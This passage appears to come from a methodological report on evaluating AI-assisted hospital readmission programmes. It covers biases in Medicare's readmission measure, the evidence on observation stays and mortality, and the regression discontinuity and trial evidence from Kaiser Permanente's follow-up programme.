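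Correcting for AI scribes will also be harder than correcting for the longer form. Ody and colleagues knew when the form changed and could reconstruct the old one by ignoring everything after the ninth diagnosis. An AI tool can add a diagnosis anywhere on the list, and clinics start using these tools on different dates. Evaluators can at least publish the raw rate beside the adjusted one, and check whether the result holds when the adjustment uses only facts a scribe can't alter, such as age and the number of earlier admissions. Dai and colleagues also suggest requiring health systems to disclose which content an AI drafted. This would let researchers see when each hospital's records began to change.

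## National data II: patients who came back but were not counted

The longer billing form distorted the number of readmissions that risk models predicted. The number hospitals recorded can also be misleading, because Medicare's measure leaves out many patients who come back.

Suppose a woman goes home after treatment for heart failure and is breathless again a week later. If a doctor in the emergency department admits her as an inpatient, that counts as a readmission. If the doctor keeps her overnight under observation, it doesn't, even though she may be on the same ward with the same staff. Her return also doesn't count if the doctor adjusts her medicines and sends her home, or if she waits until day 31 to come back. If she dies at home on day ten, she is counted as a patient who did not return.

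If the hospital had billed her first stay as observation, nothing that happened to her afterwards would count in the measure. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that about 23% of return stays within 30 days go uncounted because either the first stay or the return was an observation stay. The estimate doesn't include emergency visits.

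The table shows an invented hospital that discharges 1,000 patients a year, none of whom comes back more than once. In the second year its doctors keep more of the returning patients under observation.

| Within 30 days of discharge | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted as inpatients | 200 | 180 |
| Kept under observation | 20 | 40 |
| Treated in the emergency department and sent home | 70 | 85 |
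| All returns | 290 | 305 |
| Measured readmission rate | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Share of patients who came back | 29.0% | 30.5% |

The hospital could truthfully announce a 10% cut in readmissions in a year when 15 more patients came back.

Uncounted returns are common. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) examined 76,936 admissions in one Milwaukee hospital network between 2015 and 2023. Of the 11,633 returns within 30 days, 20% were emergency visits and 7.5% were observation stays, so the measure missed more than a quarter of them. The data came from the network's own records, which probably lack returns to unrelated hospitals. The paper doesn't break the figures down by year, so they don't show whether the uncounted share was growing.

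### Counting observation stays in the national figures

Observation stays were becoming more common nationally. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays...* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) used a 20% sample of Medicare claims, covering 8.9 million hospital stays. It calculated how 30-day returns changed, under different definitions, from the period before the HRRP became law to the period after penalties began. It used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, which avoids the coding problem.

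| Change in the adjusted rate (points) | Targeted conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only, as Medicare counts | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Observation stays also count as returns | −0.72 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Observation stays count as first stays and returns | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

Counting observation stays as both initial and return stays reduced the fall in the readmission rate for targeted conditions from 1.48 percentage points to 0.66. The programme's apparent effect, measured as the difference between targeted and non-targeted conditions, was no longer distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.33).

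These two results have different causes. Counting observation stays as returns accounts for nearly all of the shrinkage. The share of patients with targeted conditions who came back to an observation bed rose only from 1.7% to 2.9%, but the fall in readmissions was also small, so a rise of about one percentage point made a large difference. That step barely changed the programme's apparent effect, which vanished only when observation stays were also counted as first stays.

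Suppose a hospital treats 800 seriously ill patients, of whom 20% return, and 200 short-stay patients, of whom 10% return. The overall readmission rate is 18%. If the hospital starts billing the short stays as observation, the measure covers only the seriously ill patients and the rate rises to 20%, although nobody's health has changed. Observation grew from 14% to 21% of all stays for the comparison conditions, but only from 2% to 4% for the targeted ones. The measure therefore excluded many low-risk patients with comparison conditions, which hid part of the improvement in those conditions and made the HRRP look better.

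This explanation assumes that the extra observation patients would once have been inpatients. If emergency doctors would previously have sent them home, counting them adds new low-risk people to the comparison group and makes that group's improvement look too large. Sabbatini and colleagues repeated the analysis using only comparison conditions that hospitals rarely treat under observation and got nearly identical results, so this probably isn't a serious problem.

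The study doesn't rule out a benefit from the HRRP, since the comparison conditions may have benefited from it too. But in a second comparison, rates fell by about half a percentage point more at hospitals exempt from the programme than at those subject to it, whether or not observation stays were counted. The true benefit now looks more likely to be at or below the low end of Ody and Cutler's range, one avoided readmission per 300 admissions.

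### Did total returns fall at all?

Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge...*, counted every kind of return to hospital after three million stays for the targeted conditions between January 2012 and September 2015. Over that period, readmissions fell by about one per 100 discharges, while observation stays and emergency visits each rose by about one. Total returns therefore rose by about one per 100 discharges.

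The steepest fall in readmissions came between 2010 and 2012, so that study starts late. *Post-discharge acute care and outcomes following readmission reduction initiatives* (Khera, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covered 2008 to 2016 and classified each patient only by the most intensive care they came back for.

| Average yearly change (points) | Heart failure | Heart attack | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
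| Readmission | −0.51 | −0.44 | −0.33 |
| Observation stay, no readmission | +0.13 | +0.23 | +0.11 |
| Emergency visit only | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Sum | −0.34 | −0.07 | −0.16 |

These sums simply add the published figures. They are consistent with the paper's finding that total use of hospital care after discharge fell significantly for heart failure and pneumonia but not for heart attacks. By this count, other kinds of return offset about a third of the fall in readmissions for heart failure and more than four-fifths of the fall for heart attacks.

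MedPAC's 2018 report was less favourable. It found that adjusted readmissions for the conditions then in the programme fell by 2.8 points between 2010 and 2016, but by 1.7 points when observation stays were included. When emergency visits were also included, returns rose by 0.3 points.

In MedPAC's data, the share of discharges followed by an emergency visit rose by 2 percentage points over six years, and about 1.5 of those points came in 2012 alone. Emergency visits across the whole Medicare population grew much more smoothly, so the jump could come from a change in the claims or in how analysts counted them. If it did, total returns fell by about a point, which is closer to what Khera and colleagues found. Either way, returns fell by much less than readmissions.

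### Were hospitals hiding readmissions?

Most of the evidence suggests that the use of observation would have grown without the HRRP, although the penalties do give hospitals a reason to prefer it.

Zuckerman et al. (2016), which reported the large early fall in readmissions, also checked whether the hospitals that cut readmissions most had increased observation stays most, and found no significant association within hospitals. The American Hospital Association said at the time that this "disproves the notion" that fewer readmissions had led to more observation stays, and blamed the increase on overzealous auditors. MedPAC ran a similar test and found a correlation of only −0.11 between changes in readmissions and changes in observation stays. It also found that observation stays and emergency visits grew among people who hadn't recently been in hospital. *Returns to Acute Care Within 30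 Days After Hospitalization* (Nuckols, 2017) reports that observation stays and emergency visits after discharge also increased among uninsured patients and those on Medicaid, whom the HRRP doesn't cover.

Medicare's auditors are a plausible cause of the growth in observation stays. From about 2009, Medicare paid contractors to find short inpatient stays that hospitals should have billed as outpatient care. Hospitals could avoid a dispute by placing patients under observation from the start. A 2013 rule advised against inpatient admission for most stays that crossed fewer than two midnights. Wright and colleagues point out that the auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013, seven times the HRRP penalties for 2022. They also found that observation grew at almost the same pace for targeted and other conditions. After penalties began, it grew only 0.02 percentage points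 a month faster for targeted conditions.

Wright and colleagues also argue that hiding readmissions would have lost hospitals money, because observation can pay over 75% less than an inpatient stay, while the average penalty was only $217,000 a year. This argument is less convincing, because the penalty for one excess heart failure readmission is almost five times the payment for the original stay. If that stay pays $10,000, switching a returning patient to observation might lose the hospital $7,500 in payment but save it nearly $50,000 in penalties. The better argument against widespread gaming is that the data showed no difference in behaviour between penalised hospitals and others.

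Another test is to compare the use of observation before and after day 30, since a hospital trying to avoid penalties has no reason to favour it after that. Khera and colleagues found that for heart failure and pneumonia, observation grew about as fast between days 31 and 90 as in the first 30 days, while for heart attacks it grew faster in the first 30. Wright and colleagues also cite a regression discontinuity study in which hospitals without penalties used more observation for heart failure patients just before day 30 than just after. Some hospitals probably considered the 30-day limit when deciding whether to use observation, though not enough of them to explain the national trend.

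The defenders of the HRRP are mostly right about hospitals' motives. But growth in observation distorts the readmission rate just as much when it is innocent as when it is gaming. A weak correlation between hospitals doesn't rule out this distortion. If every hospital had moved the same share of returning patients to observation, the correlation would be zero and the national readmission rate would still have fallen. Wright and Sabbatini worked on both of the studies that carry their names, and the studies don't contradict each other. The programme didn't cause most of the growth in observation, but that growth made the programme look better than it was.

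### The decision in the emergency department

Hsuan, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department...*, studied the point at which a returning patient is or isn't readmitted. In their records from California, Florida and New York between 2010 and 2014, 89% of unplanned readmissions came through an emergency department.

Doctors admitted 65.8% of the returning patients whose first stay had been for a targeted condition before penalties began, and 64.8% afterwards. For other returning patients, the share stayed at 59.4%. The difference-in-differences estimate was a fall of 0.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4). The fall was concentrated in patients who came back with heart failure, where doctors have some discretion over whether to admit. The share admitted did not change among patients who came back with sepsis, a heart attack or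 a stroke.

About a quarter of the patients with targeted conditions visited an emergency department within 30 days. Multiplying that share by the 0.9-point change gives a fall of a little over 0.2 points in the readmission rate, purely from decisions about whether to admit people who had already come back. The entire programme effect in Sabbatini and colleagues' inpatient-only analysis was 0.35 points. The two studies cover different places and years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that admission decisions could account for a good part of an effect that size.

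These decisions may have been good. A patient with mild heart failure might be better off at home with a clinic appointment the next day. Researchers have looked at deaths to find out whether doctors were turning away people who needed to be admitted.

### The dispute over deaths

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, divided 8.3 million hospital stays into four periods of two and a half years, two before the HRRP was announced and two after. For heart failure, the share of patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, then by 0.49 and 0.52 points. For pneumonia, the increases over the same intervals were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Deaths after heart attacks showed no such acceleration. Most of the additional deaths were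 among patients who hadn't been readmitted. Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, said that if the programme was responsible, it might have caused 10,000 extra deaths in five years, according to a news report reproduced by NATAP, an HIV advocacy group, in *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018).

Three months earlier, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) had found no evidence of harm in much the same claims data. The study fitted a line to the monthly death rates and tested whether its slope changed when the programme was announced or when penalties started. For heart failure, the death rate after discharge rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement and 0.010 afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant. For pneumonia, the rate stopped rising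 for a while after the announcement.

These studies disagree less about heart failure than their conclusions suggest. If the monthly increase in the death rate steepened by 0.006 points, the average rate over the next 30 months would be about 0.09 points higher than on the old trend. The confidence interval in Khera's study extends to about 0.22 points, which is what Wadhera's team estimated for that period, so the non-significant result doesn't rule out a harmful effect. The studies do conflict on pneumonia, because Khera's interval allows for almost no acceleration.

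The findings conflict partly because some studies count deaths from admission and others from discharge. Deaths in hospital were falling while deaths after discharge were rising, perhaps because hospitals sent dying patients home or to a hospice sooner. In Khera's unadjusted figures, deaths from pneumonia during the stay or in the 30 days after it were about 13.2% in both 2006 and 2014. For heart failure they rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, so a change in where patients died can't fully explain the rise in deaths after discharge. When Wadhera's team counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead, the start of penalties was no longer associated with higher mortality for any condition, but the announcement of penalties was still associated with higher mortality for heart failure.

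Whether a study includes hospice patients can also affect its results. MedPAC discusses a smaller study by Gupta and colleagues (not the economist Gupta who studied penalised hospitals), in which the rise in 30-day heart failure deaths was no longer significant once they left out hospice patients. The rise in deaths within a year remained. When Wadhera's team also left out hospice patients, their result hardly changed.

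MedPAC reports that raw death rates for heart failure rose but risk-adjusted rates fell, which fits its view that inpatients had become sicker. But fuller recording of diagnoses would also lower the adjusted rate, and MedPAC accepts that this may explain some of the decline.

MedPAC also found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions had slightly larger falls in deaths. The correlation was 0.066, the same as in an earlier study by Dharmarajan and colleagues. That is mildly reassuring, but this comparison, like the test for observation stays, can't detect harm that affected all hospitals alike.

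Khera and colleagues' 2020 paper provides the most useful evidence on whether doctors turned people away. Deaths after heart failure rose among patients who never came back to a hospital, but not among those whom doctors treated in the emergency department or under observation without admitting them. If patients had been dying because doctors wrongly refused to admit them, deaths should have risen among those treated without admission. Some patients may have stayed at home because staff had discouraged them from returning, but claims data can't show that. On balance, heart failure deaths after discharge did increase, and the increase began before the HRRP, but the programme may have made it somewhat worse.

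### Patients in private Medicare plans

All of these studies have the same gap in their data. The penalties have covered only people in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, but more than half of Medicare's members now choose a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage. People who choose private plans tend to be healthier, including in ways that their recorded diagnoses don't show. Where these plans are popular, the people left in traditional Medicare are therefore sicker than their diagnoses suggest, and the local hospital seems to have too many readmissions.

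Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, estimated how penalties at 3,203 hospitals would change if they were corrected for the share of private-plan patients. The fifth of hospitals with the smallest share would pay about $31,000 more a year on average, and the fifth with the largest share would pay about $27,000 less. The correction would shift between $284 million and $297 million a year between hospitals, over half of all penalties.

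The estimate uses the share of private-plan patients as a stand-in for hidden illness. Chopra and colleagues adjusted for the type of hospital and the local population, but if hospitals with many private-plan patients also give worse care, the correction would wrongly attribute some of the effects of that care to illness. They caution against reading the results as causal. According to the University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds*, a rule due to take effect in 2026 adds private-plan patients to the measure, but it won't affect penalties for several years.

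The same shift can distort a before–after study that uses traditional Medicare claims to evaluate an AI programme. If healthier patients move to private plans while the programme is running, the hospital's readmission rate may rise even though the programme is working. Once the new rule adds those patients back, the rate may fall for no medical reason.

### What an evaluation of supervised AI should count

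The safest starting point is a fixed list of everyone who left the hospital, whatever their insurance and whether their first stay was inpatient or observation. For each person, evaluators can record every return of any kind, to any hospital, and whether the person died. Following people for 90 days would show whether a programme had merely delayed their return past day 30.

More returns aren't always bad. If a nurse phones a patient, hears that his leg is swollen and sends him to the emergency department, the visit may save his life. One way to weigh a short visit against a long stay is to count days at home:

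$$\text{days at home} = 30 - \text{days in hospital} - \text{days lost to death}$$

Days in hospital include observation and emergency visits.

| What happens in the 30 days after discharge | Counts as a readmission? | Days at home |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 30 |
| One emergency visit | No | 29 |
| Two days under observation | No | 28 |
| Five days as an inpatient | Yes | 25 |
| Death at the end of day 10 | No | 10 |

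The readmission rate does not distinguish a patient who died from one who stayed well. Days at home puts these two patients at opposite ends of the scale, and the total doesn't change when a hospital relabels an inpatient stay as observation. But the average can improve even when a programme causes deaths. In this table, a death removes 20 days and a readmission removes five, so a programme that prevented five readmissions and caused one death would show a net gain of five days. Evaluators therefore need to report deaths separately, even though most hospitals have too few patients to detect a small change in deaths.

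### When the overseer decides who counts

Human oversight makes the benefit even harder to verify if the clinician who supervises the AI also influences whether returning patients are admitted. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 250 of them come back to its emergency department within 30 days. Doctors normally admit 66% of them, so the readmission rate is 16.5%. The hospital then introduces an AI system that flags recently discharged patients, and a doctor reviews each flag. The doctor knows that a programme nurse can visit the next morning, so admits only 60%. The readmission rate drops to 15.0%, even though the same 250 people came back.

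This can happen without anyone cheating. The nurse's visit may be a good substitute for a hospital bed, and if so the programme deserves some credit. But the readmission rate would fall by the same amount if the doctor had sent home people who needed to stay.

Leaving out returning patients who aren't readmitted also biases any estimate of the oversight effect. A reviewer who influences admissions can lower the readmission rate in the group with oversight without improving anyone's health. The bias can also go the other way, because a doctor who overrides the AI's advice to send a returning patient home adds a readmission, which counts as a failure even if it saved the patient's life.

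The comparison is fairer if doctors outside the programme make the admission decisions without knowing which group a patient is in. That is hard to arrange in a busy emergency department, where the flag is on the screen. A simpler safeguard is to judge the system mainly on outcomes the reviewer doesn't classify, such as whether the patient came back at all and whether they were alive 90 days later.

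## Comparison groups and risk cut-offs: stronger evidence without randomisation

Kaiser Permanente is a health system that both insures and treats its patients. At 6 a.m. on the day inpatients are due to go home, software at its 21 hospitals in Northern California calculates their risk of readmission or death within 30 days. Patients with a risk of at least 25% get a month of follow-up from a case manager, and the rest get whatever their doctor normally arranges. A patient at 24.9% is about as healthy as one at 25.1%, so if patients just above the cut-off do noticeably better than those just below it, the follow-up is the most likely reason.

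A regression discontinuity design needs no random assignment, but it does need a risk score, a known cut-off and a rule that staff mostly follow.

### From a cut-off to an estimate

Suppose a hospital's risk scores match the readmission rates patients would have without help. The hospital phones everyone who scores 25% or above, and the calls prevent two readmissions per 100 patients called. Patients scoring between 20% and 25% have an average readmission rate of 22.5%. Those scoring between 25% and 30% would have averaged 27.5% without the calls, but average 25.5% with them. The readmission rate is still three percentage points higher in the group that got calls.

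To avoid this mistake, the analyst fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the cut-off and works out the value of each line there. The line below the cut-off reaches 25% and the line above it starts at 23%. The drop of two percentage points is the true effect of the calls.

In the notation of *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023), patient $i$ has a score $X_i$ and gets the treatment if $X_i \geq c$, where $c$ is the cut-off. The effect at the cut-off is a difference between two limits:

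$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

$Y$ is 1 for a patient who is readmitted and 0 for one who isn't, so $E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the readmission rate at score $x$. The calculation assumes that without the calls, this rate would have changed smoothly across the 25% cut-off.

*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) gives an example from 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Guidance called for a scan if the result was above a cut-off. Patients above it were about 60 years old on average, and those below it about 50. Close to the cut-off, patients on either side were much closer in age and similar in the other recorded characteristics.

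### What can go wrong at the cut-off

The comparison fails if staff can move patients across the cut-off. A nurse might see that a patient who lives alone has scored 24%, and record one more diagnosis to get him to 25%. If nurses often do this, patients just above the cut-off will be more isolated than those just below it, and the calls will look less useful than they are. If they do it for patients who seem keen to take part, the calls will probably look more useful than they are.

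The effect of the calls also can't be isolated if another service starts at the same score. If everyone at 25% or above also gets a visit from a pharmacist, the jump at 25% measures the combined effect of the calls and the visits.

Cattaneo and Titiunik describe several checks. The number of patients, their ages and their illnesses shouldn't jump at the cut-off. There should be no effect at made-up cut-offs, such as 20% or 30%, and the result should still hold when the patients closest to the real cut-off are left out. Failing any of these checks is a good reason to distrust the comparison, although passing them all doesn't prove that it is fair.

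Hospital risk scores bring further problems because software recalculates them. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses alerts for inpatients who may be getting worse. Analysts sometimes sort these patients by their highest score of the stay, but an earlier alert may have changed their care before they reached that score. Hospitals also update their models and cut-offs, while existing cut-off designs assume that both stay fixed. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) addresses this problem.

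Even a valid estimate of the calls' effect at the 25% risk cut-off doesn't show how they affect patients with a 60% risk, and a hospital may have too few patients near the cut-off to estimate the effect precisely.

### Kaiser Permanente's Transitions Program

Kaiser Permanente had enough patients for this kind of comparison. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,539,285 admissions of 739,040 people between June 2010 and December 2018. The follow-up scheme, the Transitions Program, reached all 21 hospitals between January 2016 and May 2017. Of the 411,507 discharges after it began, 80,424 were of patients above the risk cut-off.

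An earlier paper from the same team, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues' *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020), describes the follow-up. A case manager meets the patient at the bedside, phones within 48 hours of the patient getting home, tries to arrange a prompt appointment with the patient's own doctor, and then calls weekly. Patients with a predicted risk of 45% or above, or without social support, get more calls.

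The researchers also used the model to give "shadow" scores to patients from before the programme, when the score had no effect on care. This let them do a difference-in-differences analysis, with patients who scored below 25% as the comparison group. They also ran the cut-off comparison.

| Comparison | Readmission within 30 days | Death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, everyone above the cut-off | 2.5 points lower (2.0 to 3.1) | No difference (odds ratio 1.00, 0.95 to 1.04) |
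| Regression discontinuity, patients near the cut-off | 2.7 points lower (2.2 to 3.2) | 0.7 points lower (0.0 to 1.4) |

A fall of 2.7 points means one avoided readmission for every 37 patients assigned to the programme.

The 2.5-point fall may be slightly overstated. Marafino and colleagues also report this result as an odds ratio of 0.91 (the odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning). Their 2020 paper implies that about 27% of patients above the cut-off returned, and at that rate an odds ratio of 0.91 means a fall of about 1.8 points.

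The choice between percentage points and proportions, which also affected the HRRP studies, could explain the gap. Suppose the readmission rate fell from 28% to 25% among patients above the cut-off and from 9.5% to 9.0% among those below it. The difference-in-differences is 2.5 points if the analyst subtracts percentages, but a ratio of 0.91 if the analyst compares odds. The cut-off comparison avoids this choice because patients just above and just below the cut-off start from almost the same rate.

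### Why the agreement matters

Kaiser Permanente built its model on data from 2010 to 2013 and was still using it in 2018. If the model had become worse at ranking patients, readmissions would have fallen among high scorers and risen among low scorers without anyone getting better care. A difference-in-differences analysis would show that as a benefit. La Crosse's figures for high-risk and low-risk patients had the same ambiguity. But a gradual loss of accuracy would not be expected to produce a sudden jump at exactly 25%.

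The cut-off comparison has a different weakness. If staff had raised the risk scores of a few hundred healthier patients from 24% to 25%, they could have badly distorted this comparison while hardly changing the average for all 80,424 patients above the cut-off.

A sceptic could reasonably attribute either result alone to the weakness of its design. Dismissing both would require two unrelated errors of about the same size, which is possible but much less likely than either error alone.

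The agreement between the two designs does not rule out errors that affect both. Both use the same hospital records. If case managers persuaded emergency doctors to send returning patients home, both would show fewer readmissions, whether or not going home was good for the patients. Kaiser Permanente also folded its older follow-up services into the new programme. If some patients below the 25% risk cut-off lost help as a result, more of them would have returned to hospital, and the difference would have appeared in both estimates as a benefit of the programme.

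The results for deaths don't support each other in this way. Both could be right if the programme saves lives near the cut-off but not among sicker patients. But patients with scores not far above 25% probably made up much of the high-risk group, so a real fall of 0.7 points among them should have shown up in the overall average, unless deaths rose among the sickest. The interval for the cut-off estimate also reaches zero.

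In 2020 the team had reported about 300 fewer deaths a year. The programme covered 39,985 discharges in 2018, so that would be a fall in mortality of about 0.75 percentage points, close to what the cut-off estimate would give if it applied to everyone above the 25% risk cut-off. The 2021 difference-in-differences result does not support a benefit that large. The fall in readmissions is fairly convincing, but the fall in deaths needs to be tested in another study.

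### When doctors can ignore the cut-off

Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted hospital patients* explains that patients could enter the programme through a doctor's referral as well as through the software. Once patients were enrolled, case managers reached only 35.7% of them on the first attempt.

In a sharp design, everyone above the cut-off gets the help and nobody below it does. When people depart from the rule, the design is fuzzy. It would be a mistake to respond by comparing patients who joined with patients who didn't, because doctors tend to refer the patients they worry about most. The analyst keeps comparing patients by score, as a trial's intention-to-treat analysis compares them by assigned group, and then scales up the result:

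$$\text{effect of joining} = \frac{\text{jump in the readmission rate}}{\text{jump in the share who join}}$$

Suppose 90% of patients just above the cut-off join, and 30% of those just below it also join because doctors refer them. If the readmission rate drops by 1.5 points at the cut-off, joining lowers the rate by $1.5 / (0.9 - 0.3) = 2.5$ points.

The division also magnifies the uncertainty. The study of lung scans examined whether the dye used in the scan damages the kidneys. Crossing the cut-off changed a standard measure of kidney function by −0.1 units (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1), while the estimated effect of the scan itself was −0.4 units, with an interval from −4.9 to 4.0. The more often staff override a score, the smaller the jump in enrolment and the wider the interval.

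Scaling up also assumes that crossing the cut-off affects patients only by getting them the help. For the Kaiser programme, Marafino and colleagues counted everyone assigned as having received it, so the 2.7 points are the effect of assignment. If the programme helped only the 35.7% of patients whom staff reached at the first attempt, and nobody just below the cut-off received it, the effect on those reached would be about 7.6 points. That is roughly a third of the readmissions expected at this level of risk, which seems too much for a few phone calls. Later calls or doctor's appointments may have helped other patients, in which case dividing by 35.7% is wrong. The 2.7 points may also be too high.

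Fuzzy designs can therefore account for discretion that staff use after the software has produced the score, but not for changes staff make to the score itself.

They also can't show whether staff used their discretion well. The scaled estimate applies to patients who joined because their score was above the cut-off. It leaves out the patients whose care depended on human judgement, either because a doctor would have referred them at any score or because a case manager would have turned them away at any score.

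Researchers could use a risk cut-off to measure the effect of oversight if the cut-off decided which patients got a human review. For example, a hospital could automatically enrol everyone with a predicted risk above 40% and send patients between 25% and 40% to a nurse, who could turn them away. If the programme provided the same calls on both sides of 40%, a jump in the readmission rate at that score would show how the nurse's review affected patients near it.

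### Nursing homes that chose the software

Most organisations that buy AI tools don't have a cut-off like Kaiser Permanente's, so evaluators often compare buyers with non-buyers. *Interventional Analytics in Skilled Nursing Facilities Associated With Reduced Readmissions* (2024) does this for Real Time Medical Systems' software, which checks nursing-home residents' records several times a day and alerts staff when someone seems at risk. The study covers homes that got at least half of their admissions from Lancaster General Hospital in Pennsylvania. By the end of 2022, nine had the software and 12 didn't.

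In 2019 the two groups' adjusted readmission rates differed by 0.07 percentage points. In 2022 the rate was 10.94% in homes with the software and 24.21% in homes without it, a gap of 13.27 points, which is about five times the effect that Marafino and colleagues found. The gap in the abstract is 15.24 points, and the paper contains no explanation for the discrepancy.

Most of the gap opened because the homes without the software got worse. Judging by the published percentages, both groups were at about 15% in 2019. The rate then fell by about four points in homes with the software and rose by about nine in the others, where the upward trend began in mid-2020, during the pandemic. The software may have protected its users from whatever went wrong elsewhere, or the other homes may have had problems, such as losing experienced staff, that also kept them from buying new software.

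The choice to adopt the software is a confounder. A home that buys it probably has managers with some money and time to spare, and staff who will accept a new system, so it might have reduced readmissions anyway. The researchers adjusted for nursing hours, ownership and whether the home was inside a hospital, but they had no measure of management. They acknowledge that training, follow-up at home and unrecorded differences between patients could have affected the results.

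They also found that homes with the software did as well as or better than the others on four further measures, including infections and successful discharges, and took this as support for their conclusion. We would expect a well-run home to do better on all of these even without the software, so the results don't help distinguish the software's effect from that of good management.

Homes could also change groups during the study, by adopting the software or by getting a different share of their patients from the hospital. Suppose four homes have readmission rates that never change, at 10%, 14%, 22% and 26%. If the first and last have the software, both groups average 18%. If the home at 14% then buys it, the average becomes 16.7% for homes with the software and 22% for the one without, although no home has improved. The researchers used a statistical model that allowed for each home's usual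 rate, which should remove much of this problem, but with nine homes in one group and 12 in the other, a few unusual homes can still affect the result a lot.

One author was the vendor's chief medical officer until December 2023. The paper states that this person had no role in analysing the data, but its list of contributions credits the same person with statistical analysis. The paper calls for a more detailed study, but it also estimates that Medicare would save about $2.8 billion a year if the whole country matched the nine homes' rate, a figure the comparison cannot support.

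Kaiser Permanente introduced its programme at all 21 hospitals and selected most of the patients by risk score. Enthusiasm among managers or patients therefore could not easily produce a sudden change in outcomes at the 25% risk cut-off.

### What the cut-off result gives credit to

The cut-off result is good evidence that assigning patients with a predicted risk of about 25% to the Transitions Program reduced their readmissions, but it is much weaker evidence for the value of the model used to select them.

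A comparison at a cut-off can show that a service works even if the model's risk scores are useless. If a hospital gave every patient a random number from 0 to 100 and phoned everyone with 25 or more, patients with 24 and 26 would still be alike, and any difference in their readmission rates would still measure the effect of the calls.

To test the model, Kaiser Permanente would have needed to compare it with a simpler rule, such as following up everyone with two admissions in the past year. Many patients would be on both lists, so the useful comparison would be between those picked only by the model and those picked only by the rule, with enough follow-up available for either group. Vincent Liu, one of the researchers, said that "simply having a predictive model does not necessarily result in improved outcomes", and credited close work between researchers, clinicians and case managers. The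 study can't separate those contributions either.

The team's work suggests that predicted risk may be a poor basis for choosing patients. In 2020, Marafino and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how much each patient would benefit from the programme. The benefits seemed largest at predicted risks of around 15% to 35% and smaller among sicker patients. Patients below the 25% cut-off also accounted for 63% of all readmissions.

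For 2018, the researchers estimated that following up the 39,985 patients above the cut-off prevented 1,246 readmissions. They estimated that following up almost the same number of patients, chosen for the largest expected gain at each level of risk, would have prevented 2,478. The second figure is a fragile prediction because the software had never assigned anyone who scored below 25% to the programme. The estimates for those patients depend on higher-scoring patients who were similar in characteristics such as age, test results and diagnoses. Kaiser Permanente later tested the idea in a randomised trial, in which case managers could overrule the software.

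## A randomised trial with humans free to overrule: Kaiser Permanente, 2022

Kaiser Permanente had built its follow-up programme for patients at high predicted risk. Between May and December 2022, it extended the programme to randomly selected patients from a lower-risk group at 19 of its hospitals in Northern California. Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) report the results for the trial's 9,959 patients in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*.

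A model selected patients by predicting who would benefit from the programme, not who would return to hospital. About half of these patients went into the programme group, which got a month of follow-up calls, while the control group got usual care. Case managers could overrule the model by closing a referral.

Within 30 days, 7.7% of the programme group and 8.2% of the control group were readmitted as inpatients, a difference of roughly 25 readmissions in a group of about 5,000 patients. The adjusted risk ratio (the programme group's risk divided by the control group's) was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.06. That is a 6% relative reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19% reduction to a 6% increase.

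### Predicting benefit instead of risk

A risk model estimates how likely a patient is to return. A benefit model estimates how much the programme would change that:

$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

$Y(1)$ is the patient's outcome with the programme and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it, where 1 means a readmission and 0 means none. $X$ is what the records contain about the patient. If $\tau$ is −0.05, the programme lowers the risk of readmission for patients like this one by five percentage points.

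In 2020 Marafino and colleagues illustrated the difference with two imaginary patients. One has a 60% risk of readmission, which the programme would lower by 10 percentage points, and the other has a 30% risk, which it would lower by 20. If the programme has only one place left, the second patient should get it, but anyone choosing by risk score would give it to the first.

Benefit is harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. The 2020 paper used a causal forest, a method that combines thousands of decision trees. Each tree divides patients into small groups by characteristics such as age and test results. These trees separate groups that the programme seems to help a lot from groups it seems to help little, whereas ordinary decision trees separate patients who return to hospital from those who don't. Within each group, the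 estimated benefit comes from comparing the readmission rates of patients who had the programme and patients who didn't. The method forms the groups with one set of patients and measures the benefit with another, so that a chance pattern in the first set doesn't inflate the estimate.

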